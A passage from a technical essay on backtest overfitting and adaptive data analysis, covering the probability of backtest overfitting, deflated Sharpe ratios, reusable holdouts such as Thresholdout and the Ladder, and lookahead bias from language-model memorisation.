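Another approach is to repeat the selection on part of the record and see how the winner does on the rest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define that probability as the chance that the best candidate on one half of the data ranks below the median candidate on the other half. They estimate it in four steps:

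1. Put the results in a table with one column per candidate and one row per period, and cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, usually 16.
2. Choose 8 of the 16 blocks for selection and leave the other 8 for testing. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
3. For each split, find the candidate with the best score on the selection half, then find its rank $r$ among all $N$ candidates on the testing half. Its relative rank is $r/(N+1)$, with higher values for better candidates.
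4. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the relative rank is one half or less.

The method works with any score that can be computed on part of the data, and it doesn't need a formula for how much luck raises the best score. Each half of the data is used for selection as often as for testing, so a difference in length or period between the halves cannot explain a drop in the winner's rank.

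If no candidate has skill, the winner on one half of the record should be equally likely to rank anywhere on the other, so the probability should be about 0.5. Bailey and colleagues report a value close to 1 for their simulation of pure noise. The value is that high because they adjusted every candidate's returns to make its Sharpe ratio over the full record exactly zero, so a candidate that was ahead in one half had to be behind in the other.

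Their simulation of calendar trading is closer to an ordinary search. They tried 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, stop-loss and direction on about four years of random prices. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the probability of overfitting was 0.55. When they added a real effect in the first five trading days of each month, the best ratio was 1.54 and the probability fell to 0.13. The method separated the two cases well, but they also suggest a customary cut-off of 0.05, which would have rejected the real effect.

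Because the probability depends only on ranks, it can be misleadingly high or low. It is high when all the candidates are equally good, because the winner's rank is then random, even though any of them would do. If most of the candidates are terrible, a merely poor one can keep its high rank, which makes the probability low. So Bailey and colleagues also compute how often the selected candidate loses money on the testing half. They warn against including candidates that are bound to fail, leaving out trials that did badly, or using the probability as the target of a search.

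### What the tests accepted and rejected

The winning strategy from Gencay's 102 trials had a probability of overfitting of only 0.01, but its deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86 fell short of the threshold. Over the next four years, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.80 to 1.14. It earned 4.7% in total, while holding the same pool of shares earned 40.8%.

Gencay attributes the discrepancy to the other candidates, most of which lost money. The winner could therefore stay near the top of the ranking while losing nearly all of its absolute advantage. The overfitting test correctly showed that the winner was better than its rivals, but that is little help in deciding whether to invest in it.

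In a separate search on 39 exchange-traded funds, the overfitting test gave a better warning. It put the probability of overfitting at 0.80, and the Sharpe ratio of the language model's winner fell from 0.37 to −0.23 on later data. The two searches failed in different ways, and neither test alone would have explained both failures.

Gencay calls a strategy certified if the 95% interval for its Sharpe ratio on the held-out years excludes zero. Over 2017 to 2025, two strategies met this standard, and both were passive:

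- Holding a fund that tracks large US companies had a ratio of 0.85, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.53.
- Holding all 39 funds in equal amounts had a ratio of 0.71, with an interval from 0.07 to 1.46.

So some strategies pass the standard, but it rejects others that made money, including one that bought assets that had been rising and gained 55% over the nine years. The interval for that strategy ran from −0.13 to 1.24. A profit by itself proves little, since a portfolio with random weights also gained 23% over the same period.

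Five repeated searches of 18 trials each are harder to judge. All five winners made money in the held-out years, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but their deflated Sharpe ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29. Holding the pool of shares gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over the same years, so the winners may have done little more than rise with the market. Four years of data are not enough to tell whether they had any skill beyond that.

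None of these tests can correct a backtest that uses information from the future. Gencay deliberately gave one strategy the next day's returns, and its deflated ratio was 1.00.

### Moving the threshold inside the search

Researchers normally deflate a score after the search has ended. For a follow-up study, Gençay built a version in which the search itself applies the threshold. After $N$ trials the bar is

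$$B = \sqrt{V}\,m_N$$

where $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios so far. A new candidate becomes the current best only if it beats the previous best and clears the bar. At the end the system checks the current best against the final bar, and if it fails, the search reports that it found nothing it can certify.

The search can lower this bar by adding mediocre candidates. To see why, let $Q$ be the sum of the squared distances of the $N$ scores from their mean, so that $V = Q/(N-1)$. A new candidate whose score equals the mean adds nothing to $Q$, but the denominator rises to $N$. The factor $\sqrt{V}$ is therefore multiplied by $\sqrt{(N-1)/N}$, a relative fall of about $1/(2N)$. Meanwhile $m_N$, which is close to $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, rises by a relative $1/(2N\ln N)$. Adding the two changes gives

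$$\Delta \ln B \approx -\frac{1}{2N}\left(1-\frac{1}{\ln N}\right)$$

This is negative whenever $N$ is 3 or more. At 100 trials the spread factor falls by 0.50% and the count factor rises by 0.11%, so the bar falls by about 0.39%.

The same calculation for a candidate that lies $d$ standard deviations from the mean gives

$$\Delta \ln B \approx \frac{1}{2N}\left(d^2-1+\frac{1}{\ln N}\right)$$

At 100 trials, adding a candidate whose score is within about 0.88 standard deviations of the mean lowers the bar. If scores are normal, roughly 62% of candidates fall in that range. The bar still rises on average in an ordinary search, because the less common candidates far from the mean raise it by more than the others lower it. A search that produces only candidates near the mean avoids those increases. Adding 30 candidates at the mean to 30 varied trials lowers a bar of 1.00 to about 0.79, so a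 strategy that failed before may now pass.

Gençay proposes two defences. One is a minimum value for $V$, set at 0.120 based on eight earlier searches, which keeps the bar above about 0.88 after 100 trials. The other is a bar that can rise but never fall. Gençay tested both by inserting 30 near-average candidates into twelve recorded searches. The bar fell by a median of 0.18 with neither defence, by 0.05 with the minimum $V$, and, by design, not at all when it could only rise.

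The rising bar still creates an incentive to avoid unusual candidates, because any candidate with an extreme score, good or bad, could permanently raise the bar and disqualify the current best. White's resampled maxima can't be diluted in the same way, because adding a candidate never lowers them.

Gençay then ran the system with two language models on shares and funds. Of the 37 searches that used the threshold, 36 produced no discovery and one certified a strategy. All 16 searches without the threshold returned a strategy. For every strategy selected in either group, the 95% interval for its Sharpe ratio on held-out data included zero. The certified strategy had a held-out ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

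These results support the refusals only weakly. The intervals typically extended about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so they could rule out only very large advantages. Gençay also did not plant a strategy known to be good, so the study cannot show how often the threshold would reject one. The threshold more clearly saved computation. Three runs stopped after 8 or 9 trials, about a twelfth of the full budget, because the threshold had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row.

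At any given moment, the threshold is the same for every candidate, so the correction affects whether the winner is accepted but not which candidate wins, even if the second-place model is better. If an agent has to act anyway and uses the rejected winner, the model's probabilities, and therefore the agent's choice of action, are the same as before the correction.

### Whether anyone can count the trials

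All of these corrections except the fixed hurdle require a list or count of the trials. Near-copies make the count too high. The lowest estimate for Gençay's searches, 6 to 8 effective trials per hundred, measures how varied the strategies are. It could be well below the number of independent trials that would inflate the best score as much as the actual trials do.

Gençay still used the full count inside the search, because a live estimate of the effective number of trials would be easy to manipulate. Adding many near-copies would lower the bar by reducing both the estimated number of trials and the variance. In a calculation after the search, the bar based on the full count was 0.19 to 0.36 higher than one based on an effective number.

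Unrecorded trials make the count too low, and no statistical method can recover them. Harvey and colleagues note that they could observe published factors but not those that researchers tried and abandoned. In their hypothetical example, researchers test 700 factors and publish 100, half of them false. A reader who sees only the 100 has no direct way to learn about the other 600. White notes that allowing for other people's searches would require the performance records of their models too. Sullivan, Timmermann and White partly addressed this problem in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*. They expanded an earlier study's 26 trading rules to a much larger set before applying the reality check to 100 years of US share prices. They could do this because traders' rules follow known patterns that a researcher can list.

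The ideas in a language model's training text are much harder to list. Gencay's system recorded every strategy the model tested, but it also prompted the model with themes such as momentum and low volatility. Researchers had studied these themes for decades, and Harvey and colleagues' catalogue includes both momentum and volatility. The model therefore started from ideas that had already passed other people's tests, and the count of 102 includes none of those tests.

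This matters more when the recorded search is small. The threshold grows slowly with $N$, so with the same spread of scores it would take about 3,000 trials to raise it from 1.21 to the winner's 1.69. At 10,000 trials the deflated figure would fall from 0.86 to about 0.37. The effect is much larger when a researcher reports a single trial, because with $N = 1$ there is no selection to correct and the luck threshold is zero. If the idea was in fact the best of 100 that others had tried on the same data, the threshold should be about 2.5 standard errors. Gencay argues that a hypothesis fixed in advance should face a lower hurdle, but that holds only if nobody chose it for its past performance on the test data.

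Inherited trials do not inflate a score if the earlier researchers used different events, and the luck in those events is unrelated to the luck in the events being scored. For example, a factor selected on prices up to 2014 can be tested on prices from 2017 to 2021 without the earlier trials inflating its score. But a language model trained on text from those later years could still get an inflated score if the text reported which strategies did well.

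Even with complete records, someone has to decide which trials belong to a search. In Gencay's experiments, holding the US index fund from 2017 to 2021 received a figure of 0.98 when treated as a hypothesis fixed in advance, but 0.31 when deflated by the language model's 102 trials. Gencay considers the higher figure correct because nobody had searched for the fund. The same question applies to the five repeated searches. Each winner was judged against a threshold based on the 18 trials in its own search, but an operator who ran all five searches and kept the best result would have to count all 90 trials.

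## Search that learns from its scores, and the reusable holdout

The corrections that count trials assume the list of candidates was fixed before any were scored. Many automated searches are adaptive, meaning they use the scores of earlier candidates to decide what to try next. A language model does this when it reads its results and rewrites its best program. A designer can record every trial of such a search and still learn almost nothing about the inflation from the count.

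### A vote among a thousand guessers

Take the 200 questions and 1,000 candidates that answer by coin flip. Instead of keeping the best one, the search combines them:

1. Score all 1,000 candidates.
2. Invert every candidate that scored below 50%, so that each yes becomes a no and each no a yes.
3. Build one more candidate, which answers each question with the majority vote of the others.

The vote gets about 96% of the test questions right, or 193 of 200. On new questions it gets 50%.

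To see where the 96% comes from, consider how far a guesser's score typically lies from 50%. The score has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, and the average distance of a normal variable from its mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations. With 200 questions that is 2.8 points. After the inversion every guesser is on the right side of 50%, so on any given test question each voter is right with probability 52.8%. Among $k$ voters the expected majority for the right answer grows in proportion to $k$, while the random variation in the count grows only with $\sqrt k$. The majority is therefore right with probability

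$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac12 + \frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac kn}$$

The approximation on the right holds when $k$ is well below $n$. In that range, the inflation of a vote grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, while the inflation of the best single guesser grows only with $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$.

| Guessers scored | Best single guesser | Majority vote | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
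| 10 | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| 100 | 59% | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 96% | 50% |

Knowing the exact trial count, 1,001, does not help here. The vote easily passes both White's reality check, which required 128 right answers from the best of 1,000 independent guessers, and the deflated score, which required 135. The vote's score is wrong by 46 points, well beyond the 16-point Hoeffding margin for 1,000 candidates, because that margin covers only candidates that the designers could have listed in advance. If the scores had been different, the search would have inverted different guessers and built a different vote. A union bound over all $2^{1000}$ votes that 1,000 guessers allow gives a margin of 132 points, which is too wide to rule anything out.

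Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analyse this attack on machine learning leaderboards, where competition entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a holdout. Their attacker discards the guessers below 50% instead of inverting them, which halves the number of voters, but the gain in score still grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$. They prove that the attack works even if every reported score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt n$, or 7 percentage points on 200 questions. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places, which would not prevent the attack on any holdout of up to ten billion examples.

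Ordinary analysis can overfit a holdout set by using it to select variables. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulate an analyst who has 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables, none of them related to the yes-or-no label. The analyst picks the 500 variables that correlate most strongly with the label in the training data, then keeps those whose correlation has the same sign in both sets and is large enough in both. The remaining variables vote on the label. The resulting classifier is over 63% accurate on both the training data and the holdout, but only 50% accurate on fresh data. Its holdout score is misleading because the analyst used the same holdout to select variables, keeping those that correlated with the label there by chance.

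### How noise protects a holdout

The number of candidates that a holdout can score accurately grows exponentially with its size if the designers fix all candidates in advance, but only in proportion to its size if the search adapts to exact scores. On 200 questions, it takes about 250 fixed guessers to produce an expected best score of 60%, while an adaptive search can reach the same expected score with a vote among 20. On 800 questions, it takes about 70 million fixed guessers or a vote among 80. Using new questions for every candidate would prevent the problem, but the data needed would also grow in proportion to the number of candidates.

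Dwork and colleagues found a better method in privacy research. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect what an algorithm reports. A randomised algorithm $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record, and for any set of outputs $O$,

$$\Pr[M(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S') \in O]$$

Adding noise to a score achieves this. Changing one of 200 answers moves a score by half a point. If the designers add Laplace noise (symmetric, with exponential tails) at a scale of 5 points, changing one answer alters the probability of any reported score by a factor of at most $e^{0.5/5}$, so one such report has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1.

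Privacy implies generalization because a candidate can only overfit a test if it depends on the particular questions in it. Suppose a private search produces a candidate from the questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Now replace $x_i$ with a new question and run the search again. Privacy ensures that the probability of ending up with a candidate that answers $x_i$ correctly changes by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. But the second search never had access to $x_i$, so its candidate gets $x_i$ right only as often as it would any new question. Averaging over all $n$ questions gives

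$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{true accuracy}]$$

The average inflation is thus at most $e^\varepsilon - 1$, which is close to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Dwork and colleagues prove the stronger result that the gap between score and true accuracy exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $6e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$.

The designers do not need to know how the search chooses its candidates. Anything computed from private outputs is itself private, so a search that learns about the holdout only through noisy scores is private as a whole. Its total $\varepsilon$ does grow with every score, but only about as fast as the square root of their number. Noise of scale $b$ gives a single score an $\varepsilon$ of $1/(nb)$, and $k$ scores a total of roughly $\sqrt k/(nb)$. To keep both the noise and the inflation near a tolerance $\tau$, the designers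 can therefore report about

$$k \approx n^2\tau^4$$

scores, ignoring constants and logarithms. The budget has gone from linear in $n$ to quadratic.

This helps only when the holdout is large. For a tolerance of 10 points, the formula allows 10,000 scores on 10,000 questions, where a vote among about 1,000 guessers would exceed that tolerance if scores were exact. On 200 questions it allows only 4 scores, while the vote would need 20 exact ones. Noise also fails without a limit on the number of scores. If normal noise with a standard deviation of 7 points is added to every reported score, a vote among 1,000 guessers gets 79% of the 200 questions right instead of 96%, but 5,000 guessers bring it back to 96%.

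### Limits on any efficient method

Hardt and Ullman proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) that cleverer noise could not extend the budget very far. No efficient algorithm with $n$ samples can accurately answer more than about $n^3$ adaptively chosen queries, where each query is for how often some yes-or-no property holds in the whole distribution, such as whether a candidate's prediction is correct. Steinke and Ullman lowered the limit to about $n^2$ in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014), which matches what simple noise achieves.

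In Hardt and Ullman's proof, the analyst recovers the hidden sample one record at a time. In each round, the analyst asks about $n^2$ queries built from a fingerprinting code, a tool originally designed for watermarking digital content. Accurate answers to these queries reveal one record. The analyst also encrypts parts of the queries so the algorithm cannot learn about the distribution from them. After about $n$ rounds, the analyst has almost the whole sample and can easily write queries that the algorithm will answer badly.

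The result depends on several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography relies on them.
- The algorithm must run in a reasonable time. Without that restriction, Dwork and colleagues can answer nearly exponentially many queries by a method whose running time grows with the number of possible records.
- The data has many dimensions, so that the number of possible records grows faster than any power of $n$. With few possible records, a sample would soon resemble the whole distribution.
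- The analyst knows the true distribution and is trying to make the algorithm fail.

Hardt and Ullman also prove a version without the first two assumptions. If each record has about $n^3$ bits, even an algorithm with unlimited computing power fails after about $n^3$ queries.

Forecasting questions with long texts attached probably have enough dimensions for these results to apply. The last assumption fits less well, because a search that already had the true distribution would not need a backtest. The lower bounds rule out a general guarantee, but an ordinary search may do far less damage than this analyst.

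### Thresholdout

The lower bounds apply to algorithms that return an accurate number for every query using only the hidden sample. Dwork and colleagues avoid these bounds with Thresholdout, an algorithm that mostly returns training scores, which the search could have computed without it. The search can use the training set freely but can access the holdout only through Thresholdout. The designers choose a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\sigma$ and a budget $B$.

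1. Add Laplace noise of scale $2\sigma$ to the threshold.
2. For each candidate that the search submits, compute its score on the training set and on the holdout.
3. If the two scores differ by no more than the noisy threshold plus fresh noise of scale $4\sigma$, report the training score.
4. Otherwise, report the holdout score plus noise of scale $\sigma$, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for the threshold.
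5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points. If a candidate scores 56% on the training set and 54% on the holdout, the reusable holdout will usually report 56%, which reveals only that the two scores are close. If a candidate scores 75% on the training set and 52% on the holdout, it reports a score near 52% and uses up one unit of the budget.

To answer $m$ queries to within $\tau$, with a probability of failure of at most $\beta$, the holdout must have a size of the order of

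$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}}\right\}$$

The fraction on the left is the holdout size that $m$ candidates fixed in advance would need. The rest accounts for adaptivity and depends mainly on how many candidates overfit the training set. The search can submit a number of candidates exponential in $n$, as long as fewer than about $n^2$ of them overfit.

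When Dwork and colleagues reran their simulated analyst using Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true 50%. In another simulation, they gave 20 of the variables a weak but real relationship to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The best possible classifier for that data would get about 61% right, which is less than the 63% that a classifier no better than chance had scored on the ordinary holdout.

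The settings in these simulations were looser than the theorem requires. For 1,000 queries, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, the theorem sets $\sigma$ at about 0.01 points. Noise that small gives a single answer an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 only if the holdout has about 100,000 questions. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the proof's values for direct use, but a designer who uses other values has evidence from simulations instead of a guarantee.

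Thresholdout also depends on training scores being a useful guide to holdout scores. If a search produces models that memorise their training data, nearly every candidate will score close to 100% on that data and far lower on the holdout. Each of these candidates uses up one unit of the budget, so the algorithm soon stops returning scores.

### Revealing only whether a candidate passes

The designers can also limit what the search learns without adding noise. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no to questions about the holdout, such as whether a candidate got at least 128 of 200 right. It stops answering after a set number of yeses.

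As long as every answer is no, the search gets no information that could change which candidates it tries, so anyone with a copy of the search could list them in advance. If the search stops at the first yes, 1,000 trials therefore involve at most 1,000 fixed candidates, and the counting argument applies again. A pass mark of 128 keeps the chance of passing any coin-flipper at about 5%. If the search may continue until the third yes, the candidates it tries depend on when the first two came. Across all possible sequences of answers, it could test about 170 million different candidates, and the Hoeffding margin rises from 16 points to 24. In the majority-vote attack, half the guessers score above 50%, so a search using that mark with no limit on yes answers would again have $2^{1000}$ possible outcomes.

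The Generic Holdout, which Nakkiran and Błasiok proposed in 2018, applies this idea to researchers who need only one or a few true hypotheses. They explore one part of the data freely and learn from the other part only whether a hypothesis holds there. The number of hypotheses they can test is then exponential in $n$ again. But the designers must choose the pass mark before the search, and the search returns the first candidate that passes, even if a much better one would have come later.

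### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, keeps track of the best candidate so far. In terms of accuracy, it works like this:

1. Keep the best score released so far.
2. If a new candidate beats that score by more than a margin $\eta$, release the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
3. Otherwise, release the old best score again.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the released score can rise only about $1/\eta$ times, however many candidates the search submits. A list of when each rise happened and what the new score was describes everything that the search has learned. For $k$ candidates, that list takes at most

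$$\left(\frac1\eta+2\right)\log_2\frac{4k}{\eta}$$

bits, and the union bound needs to cover only the candidates that correspond to a list of this length. A smaller margin makes the released scores more precise but allows more of them. Blum and Hardt find the best balance at a margin of about $n^{-1/3}$, ignoring logarithms, which keeps the error of the best score to the order of $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. They also show that no method can bring the error below the order of $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, even for fixed candidates. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduces the error to about $n^{-0.4}$ with a randomised version.

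The lower bounds don't apply to the Ladder because it gives no estimate for candidates that fail to improve on the best so far. This also defeats the majority vote, because only about seven of 1,000 random scores set a new record, so the attacker gets about seven informative votes instead of 1,000. In Blum and Hardt's simulation with 4,000 holdout labels, the vote was no more biased than the best of the same number of random guessers would be.

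The guarantee is weak for small tests. With 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, the proof gives a margin of more than 60 points on 200 questions and still about 8 points on 100,000.

Blum and Hardt therefore also tested a practical version, which sets the margin at about one standard error of the difference between the new candidate and the best one so far. They applied it to 1,785 submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, and the few differences among the top ten were not statistically significant. But the entrants had hardly overfitted the leaderboard, so this test shows only that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already accurate. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the simulated attack.

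Blum and Hardt suggest that heavy reuse of a holdout sometimes does little damage because analysts who use it only to check whether their latest model is well ahead of their best one are already following the Ladder's rule. Autoresearch, the agent that keeps a change only if it improves the validation score, comes close to this rule but accepts any improvement, however small. Any agent that also reads the scores of its failed attempts gets information that the Ladder would withhold. *Climbing a shaky ladder* points out that tuning a model's settings and deciding when to stop training are also cases where only the best score matters.

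According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), when one participant has $M$ accounts, each with its own Ladder, achieving a given accuracy takes about $M$ times as many samples. A hundred agents that share their findings are in the same position as one participant with a hundred accounts, so the designers should run a single Ladder for all of them.

### When the designers know what the questions look like

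The quadratic limit applies to methods that must work for every distribution. Huh (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, gives an efficient method that returns a number for every query and needs data that grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. Both the search and the method must be able to draw examples from a known prior distribution. The true distribution must be dense relative to this prior, meaning that no record is more than $1/\lambda$ times as likely under the true distribution as under the prior.

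Yes-or-no questions can meet this condition if the designers can generate typical questions, even if they don't know the answers. Pairing each question with a coin-flip answer gives a suitable prior with $\lambda = 1/2$, because the true probability of an answer is at most twice the 1/2 that a coin flip gives it.

Huh's method answers queries from a rough internal summary of the holdout and compares each answer with the actual holdout score. If the gap is more than about half the tolerance, it reports the rounded holdout score and corrects the summary. The cap on corrections does not depend on the number of queries, so a short list again describes everything the search has learned from the holdout.

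The constants in the proof are large, however. For a tolerance of 10 percentage points, 95% confidence and 1,000 queries, they require about 240 million examples. Testing each of the 1,000 candidates on its own fresh examples would take about 530,000 in total. Huh's method needs less data than this kind of testing only above roughly 400,000 queries. Some automated searches are that large, but few historical records contain hundreds of millions of independent events.

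### Which guarantees hold for history

All these methods assume that the search learns about the holdout only through the results they report. Competition organisers can meet this condition by keeping the answers secret, but a backtest uses past events, such as last year's share prices or election results, that are already public. Candidates can therefore depend on the holdout through memorised answers or ideas that other people have already tested on the same events. The methods' noise does not mask this dependence, so the proof that privacy prevents overfitting no longer applies. Designers can still limit what the search learns from its scores, but those scores may be only part of its information about the holdout.

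Most of the guarantees also assume independent records, but historical events often occur together. Suppose the 200 questions fall into 20 groups of ten, and the questions in each group share an answer because they depend on the same election. A candidate that gives one answer per group is effectively answering only 20 questions. The best of 1,000 such guessers should score about 85% instead of 61%, and a vote among only 100 of them reaches 96%.

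With stronger dependence, even a single candidate fixed in advance can get a meaningless score. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) gives an example in which every value in the sample is ½. Two distributions are equally likely to produce that sample, one with a true average of ¼ and the other with ¾. A backtest that uses only calm years has a similar defect if the agent needs to know what happens in a crisis.

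Rapoport and colleagues therefore consider only concentrated queries, whose average on a new sample would almost always be close to the true value. Even so, adding noise to the scores protects only about $n$ adaptive queries, compared with $n^2$ for independent data. In their attack, the sample consists of a few values repeated many times. The analyst submits random yes-or-no functions of the possible values, uses the noisy answers to work out which values are in the sample, and then submits a query that is true of those values and almost no others. Adding more noise does not raise the limit. The result covers methods that add independent noise to each average, and it leaves open whether a different technique, or a stronger assumption about the data, could allow $n^2$ queries again.

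The guarantees based on short descriptions are less affected by correlation. Dwork and colleagues prove that limiting the number of bits the search receives also limits how much adaptivity can multiply the chance of a misleading score. This works for any distribution over datasets, including correlated ones, provided that the score of one fixed candidate is reliable to begin with. The pass-or-fail methods and the Ladder can therefore still work on correlated data if the designers replace the number of questions with the number of independent groups. For 20 groups, 1,000 trials and a stop at the first yes, the margin is 51 points. The reasoning is still valid, but the record is far too short for a search of that size.

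Differential privacy also gives a guarantee for any distribution, but a weaker one. For independent data, an $\varepsilon$ close to the tolerance is enough. Without independence, the general proof requires an $\varepsilon$ close to the square of the tolerance, even when fixed candidates' scores are as reliable as on independent data. For a tolerance of 10 points, $\varepsilon$ must then be about 0.01 instead of 0.1, which takes ten times as much noise for a single score.

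The historical record also keeps growing while a search runs. *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2024) extends the privacy guarantee to an analyst who can choose when to submit queries as data arrives. The error bound contains a term proportional to the ratio of the final size to the initial size, so this term triples if the record grows from 200 questions to 600. The designers can offset this increase with a stricter privacy setting. When the ratio is fixed, the number of queries can still grow with the square of the final size, as it can for a static dataset.

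But Marchant and Rubinstein assume that old and new records come independently from the same distribution, and leave changing distributions to future work. If customers renewed their contracts for different reasons in the last 400 questions than in the first 200, even a candidate chosen without search could have an accurate score on the old questions and do badly on the new ones. Limiting what the search learns from its scores would not prevent that.

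## When the search already knows what happened

The corrections for search assume that a high score comes from skill, luck or both. A high score can also come from leakage, meaning information about the tested events that a candidate will not have when it makes real predictions. Unlike selection, leakage can inflate a score even when only one candidate is tested.

Suppose a candidate has memorised the answers to 40 of the 200 questions and flips a coin for the other 160. It should get 120 right, the same 60% as a candidate with some skill and no memorised answers, but on new questions it should get only 50%. A holdout won't reveal the problem if the candidate has also memorised a fifth of the answers there. Adding questions makes the problem worse, because a larger test reduces the effect of luck but not of leakage. If the candidate has memorised a fifth of 800 answers, it should still score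 60%, which is now 5.7 standard errors above chance instead of 2.8.

### How much hindsight a candidate can carry

A table that lists all 200 answers scores 100%, but it is easy to detect. Writing it down takes 200 bits, and at that length the description-length margin is about 60 points, more than the 50 points by which the table beats chance.

A language model trained on text about the period may do nearly as well with a prompt of a few words. The bound no longer helps, because description length counts the bits needed by someone who has not seen the test data, and this model was exposed to it in training. The reproduction test of Bertran and colleagues, in which one agent rebuilds another's strategy from a short prompt, could fail for the same reason. If the rebuilding agent was also trained on the answers, it can reproduce a score that came from memorization.

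A theory is harder to judge when the people who wrote it lived through the tested period, even if they used no data from it. Suppose economists in 2012 write a theory of bank failures, fit it to data up to 2006 and test it on the years 2007 to 2010. They fit the theory without data from the financial crisis, but they may have included bank debt because of the crisis. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) proposes a test for tasks given to language models that also applies here, which is whether an analyst's answer would differ if they knew what happened later. If the economists would have written a different theory in 2006, the 2012 theory's score is partly due to hindsight.

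The number of theories they chose from limits how much hindsight can inflate the score. If hindsight led them to pick one of eight theories that had seemed equally plausible, it supplied 3 bits of information and can raise the expected score no more than keeping the best of eight trials would. If the theories answer all 200 questions by coin flip, that expected score is 55%. A single bit can raise the score far more when the questions share a cause. If 150 of the 200 answers depend on whether a crisis occurred, choosing the theory that predicts one is enough to score about 88%, even with guesses on the other 50.

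### A strategy that used the next day's return

Gencay planted a strategy that traded on each share's return for the following day. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design period (2017 to 2021) and 51.5 in the held-out period (2022 to 2025). Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the highest possible value.

Deflation tests whether luck could explain a score. Given the spread of scores in Gencay's 102-trial search, the number of trials needed to produce a ratio of 34.7 by luck would have more than a thousand digits, so luck could not explain this one. Testing on the held-out years did not reveal the leak because the strategy had the next day's returns in those years too. It would fail only in live trading, where those returns do not yet exist.

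No other statistic computed from the scores could have detected it. A strategy that used no future information but happened to hold the same positions every day would earn the same returns, so every Sharpe ratio, p-value and ranking computed from them would also be the same. The two strategies would differ only in the information they used, which the returns don't record.

Gencay advises anyone who sees a two-digit Sharpe ratio to suspect the data. That advice relies on outside knowledge of what traders can achieve, and it helps only with large leaks. If the strategy had access to the next day's returns on just 12% of days and placed random bets of the same size on the others, its ratio would be about 1.7. The best candidate in the 102-trial search scored 1.69 without access to future returns.

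### What language models remember

A language model can leak future information into a backtest even when every input is correctly dated, because it has learned from later text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ends in October 2023, for the US unemployment rate in past months. Its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before that cutoff and 0.26 for months after it. When given sets of undated front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, it named the exact day for 47% of the sets from before the cutoff and 8% of those from after it.

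The model's recall also varied with company size. Over roughly the last ten years before the cutoff, its errors for month-end share prices averaged 3% for the largest companies and 15% for the smallest. A backtest may therefore favour strategies that trade in large companies simply because the model has memorised more about them.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that skill cannot be distinguished from memory using a model's outputs alone. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the trained model, and $\theta_t$ the parameters that the same training would have produced using only text up to date $t$. The researcher wants the forecast $f_{\theta_t}(q)$ for a question $q$ but observes only $f_{\theta}(q)$, which is compatible with any value of $f_{\theta_t}(q)$. A correct answer may be recalled from the training data, while a wrong one may be a real forecasting error or an imitation of what people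 believed at the time.

Estimating the average effect of memory requires an extra assumption, such as that questions from before and after the cutoff are equally hard. It also requires many questions. If 150 of the 200 questions predate the cutoff, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 8 points, so a leak worth 10 points would usually go unnoticed. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation. But a clean result from any such test is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised the answers, because a different prompt may reveal a memory that the first did not.

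*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on 201 questions that resolved before the earliest model's cutoff and 276 that resolved after the latest. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so the later questions were barely harder. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, which has an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204. But GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen.

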